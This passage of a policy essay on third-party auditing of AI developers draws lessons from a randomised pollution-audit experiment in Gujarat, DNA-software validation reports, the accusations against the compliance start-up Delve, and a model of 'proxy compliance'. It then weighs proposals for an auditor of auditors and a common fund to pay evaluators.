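The FRONTIER Act would be a harder test of their support, because it would let an outsider judge whether a developer's safety limits are strict enough. MLex reported that in September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked for federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The quoted statement does not address who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

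## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from Gujarat

Under the Illinois law and both federal texts, AI developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Nearly all audit markets work this way. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported that audited companies hired their auditors directly in every market they knew of. They tested an alternative for audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

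### How plants bought clean reports

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996. A certified private firm visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. It then sends the readings to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the prices suggest that many audits were not genuine, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), while plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said that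 a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably never took all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

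1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

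Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The comparison, across eight pollutants, gave these approximate results:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

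Under the old system, auditors' false readings also tended to fall just under the limit. For particles in chimney gas, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of repeat measurements. Under the new rules, the auditors' share fell to 39%, still above the 14% of repeat measurements in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one. The difference therefore came from how the market worked, not just from which firms took part.

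About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator punished the worst violations most harshly. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up fewer than 10% of its responses to inspection readings just over the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit.

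A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

### Which change mattered most

Nobody can tell from the Gujarat experiment how much each of the new rules mattered, because every plant under them was subject to them all. The researchers had too few plants to test each rule separately, and they expected the rules to depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. If someone checked their work but plants still chose their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. An auditor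 whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would have a reason to skip it.

Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes.

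Lawmakers therefore can't copy only the flat fee and expect Gujarat's results. Illinois similarly forbids audit fees that depend on the outcome, but an AI developer can still hire a more lenient firm the next year.

### How far the result carries over to AI

This design suits pollution because the legal limit is a number and a second team can sample the same chimney. Among AI laws, New York City's bias audit is the closest match. The city could assign auditors to employers, pay them from a common fund and have someone recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records. But Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the study. New York's law doesn't prohibit any impact ratio, so accurate audits there would mainly help applicants and their lawyers.

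The comparison with Gujarat is much weaker for the most advanced AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk. Small differences in the model version, or in when an evaluator sends a request, can change a result. If a second evaluator got a different result, officials could not easily tell whether the first had been dishonest, careless or neither.

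Random assignment also works better in a large market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, whereas perhaps a few hundred people worldwide specialise in testing frontier models for safety, and they would serve only a few developers. Auditors also need time to understand such companies, and a new auditor every year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in cases like this.

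### Audits that meet a standard and miss its purpose

An honest auditor can still do a poor audit if the standard is vague. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines the software that American crime laboratories use to work out whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a mixed sample. Laboratories must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 national standard, ASB 018, describes how. The tests are meant to establish which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, so that laboratories don't use it on others.

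The researchers examined five published test reports from four laboratories. All five could be read as complying with the standard, but none of the laboratories had used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample. Maryland's state police laboratory found that in up to 16% of tests the software missed people whose DNA was present, and described this as expected. New York City's laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice certain errors, but did not test whether analysts would. In the same study, users underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures.

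The standard's wording allows this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, but they do not have to state any limits on use. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established. A judge cannot exclude results on that ground if the laboratory never sets a range. In another case, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence, much as Edelman found that judges came to trust employers' visible policies.

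The study has limits. The researchers deliberately chose the most lenient reading of each requirement, three of the five reports were older than the standard, and five reports may not be typical of the roughly 90 American laboratories that use this software. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such evidence. The laboratories also lacked independence, because they were responsible for testing software they wanted to use, and in at least one case its developer apparently did much of the work. But an auditor chosen at random could have applied the same wording and written much the same report. Illinois's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" carries a similar risk.

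### The accusations against Delve

Compliance software creates another way to produce reports that mean little. The start-up Delve sells software that automates compliance work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former client accused Delve of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they complied with privacy and security rules, The American Bazaar reported. The writer had compared what appeared to be leaked SOC 2 reports, a common type of security audit report. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the writer said every report used identical language about how well one security procedure worked.

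Delve called the accusations misleading. It said that its templates were "starting points only", that customers had to review and finalise their own documents, and that some overlap was normal because many companies adopt the same controls.

The start-up accelerator Y Combinator then dropped Delve (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). Delve also removed audit firms it considered substandard from its network and offered customers free new audits, according to Observatorio Global's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Delve's co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

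These reports confirm that Delve was accused and that the accusations had consequences, but they do not establish that it faked any evidence. Even if it did not, its business model raises a concern because it supplied templates for the evidence and also kept a network of firms that audited its customers. An auditor who gets work through such a network has a reason to please the software company as well as the client, but rules on auditors' independence usually cover only the auditor's ties to the client.

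### Why good paperwork and harm can coexist

Companies can also do the paperwork and little else without anyone cheating. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how. In the model, a developer sells an AI system to a customer that demands a minimum amount of documentation and access for testing. The developer decides how much to open its system to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm.

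Disclosing more than the minimum costs the developer money and makes faults easier to prove, so it discloses only the minimum. It spends on safety only while each extra improvement costs less than the penalties it avoids, and it pays penalties only when someone can prove harm. A customer that would find it expensive to change supplier looks for faults less, because it can do little with what it learns. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the developer does exactly what the visible requirement demands and prevents less harm than would be best for society.

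In the worked example, a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the developer does nothing. The minimum documentation alone gives an 18% chance that someone could prove the harm. With the assumed costs and penalties, the developer reduces the chance of harm by as many percentage points as its chance of being caught, so the chance of harm falls to 42% without any monitoring by the customer. It falls to 37% if the customer is nearly locked in and monitors a little, and to 27% if changing supplier is easier and the customer monitors more.

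Suppose independent auditors raise the developer's exposure by 42 points, from 18 to 60. That is enough to make the developer remove the harm completely, even if the customer is locked in.

The model uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism and includes only one developer. It also assumes that auditors are independent. Burnat and Davidson warn that captured audits would add little, so the result depends on the independence that Gujarat's old system lacked.

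In the model, holding the developer liable for the harm itself also makes the developer safer, even when inspections are weak. The lawsuit shield in the first version of California's SB 813 would have had the opposite effect.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms. The non-profit would need government approval for its standards and could punish bad auditors, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. The proposal's many co-authors include people from the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the certifier UL Solutions and Fathom. Some of their employers could gain from a larger audit market, but the proposal would also put those employers under inspection.

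Such a board would fill the gap in Illinois, where nobody inspects the auditors. It would come closest to Gujarat's repeat measurements if its inspectors reran some of the tests instead of only reading the auditors' files. They would need better access than evaluators get now, because developers usually give outsiders a few weeks at most with a new model and sometimes change it during the tests.

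The PCAOB plans a 2027 budget of $350 million to oversee a much larger industry, so a board for AI should cost far less. Staff may be harder to find than money. The board would have to recruit from the same small field as METR and Apollo Research, which in early 2026 had at most about 50 and about 20 employees respectively. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which would make recruitment even harder.

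Inspectors still need a standard precise enough to apply, or they could approve audits as empty as some of the DNA reports. An inspectorate also does not change who hires the auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying their auditors and did not require them to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had supported such a requirement.

### A common fund for evaluators

The other remedy is to stop developers from paying auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues list options including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or by companies that use AI in high-stakes work. They think even a small levy could pay for many more evaluations. Because the evidence is thin, they call for research rather than recommend a particular funding model.

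Paying auditors from a fund removes their fear of losing a client's fee only if someone other than the developer also chooses the auditor. Otherwise the developer can keep picking the most lenient firm at the fund's expense. Developers are likely to object to showing their most secret work to an auditor they did not choose. Secure rooms and strict confidentiality agreements would partly address that objection.

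A fund also needs to pay auditors enough. Gujarat's flat fee was almost twice what plants had been paying, and the repeat measurements cost extra. Whoever runs the fund gains power over the auditors, so a fund run by an industry body could restore much of the developers' influence. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate reports, but mainly about the losses they cover, and a catastrophe could cause far more damage than any policy would pay for.

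Evaluators paid by a charity or a levy still have a reason to soften bad news, because they currently rely on developers' goodwill to test future models. A fund for evaluators would therefore have to come with a legal right to test those models.

Auditors might accept such a system. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more audit firms volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because the pay and conditions were better than usual. Firms that also sell consulting to the companies they audit would have more to lose.
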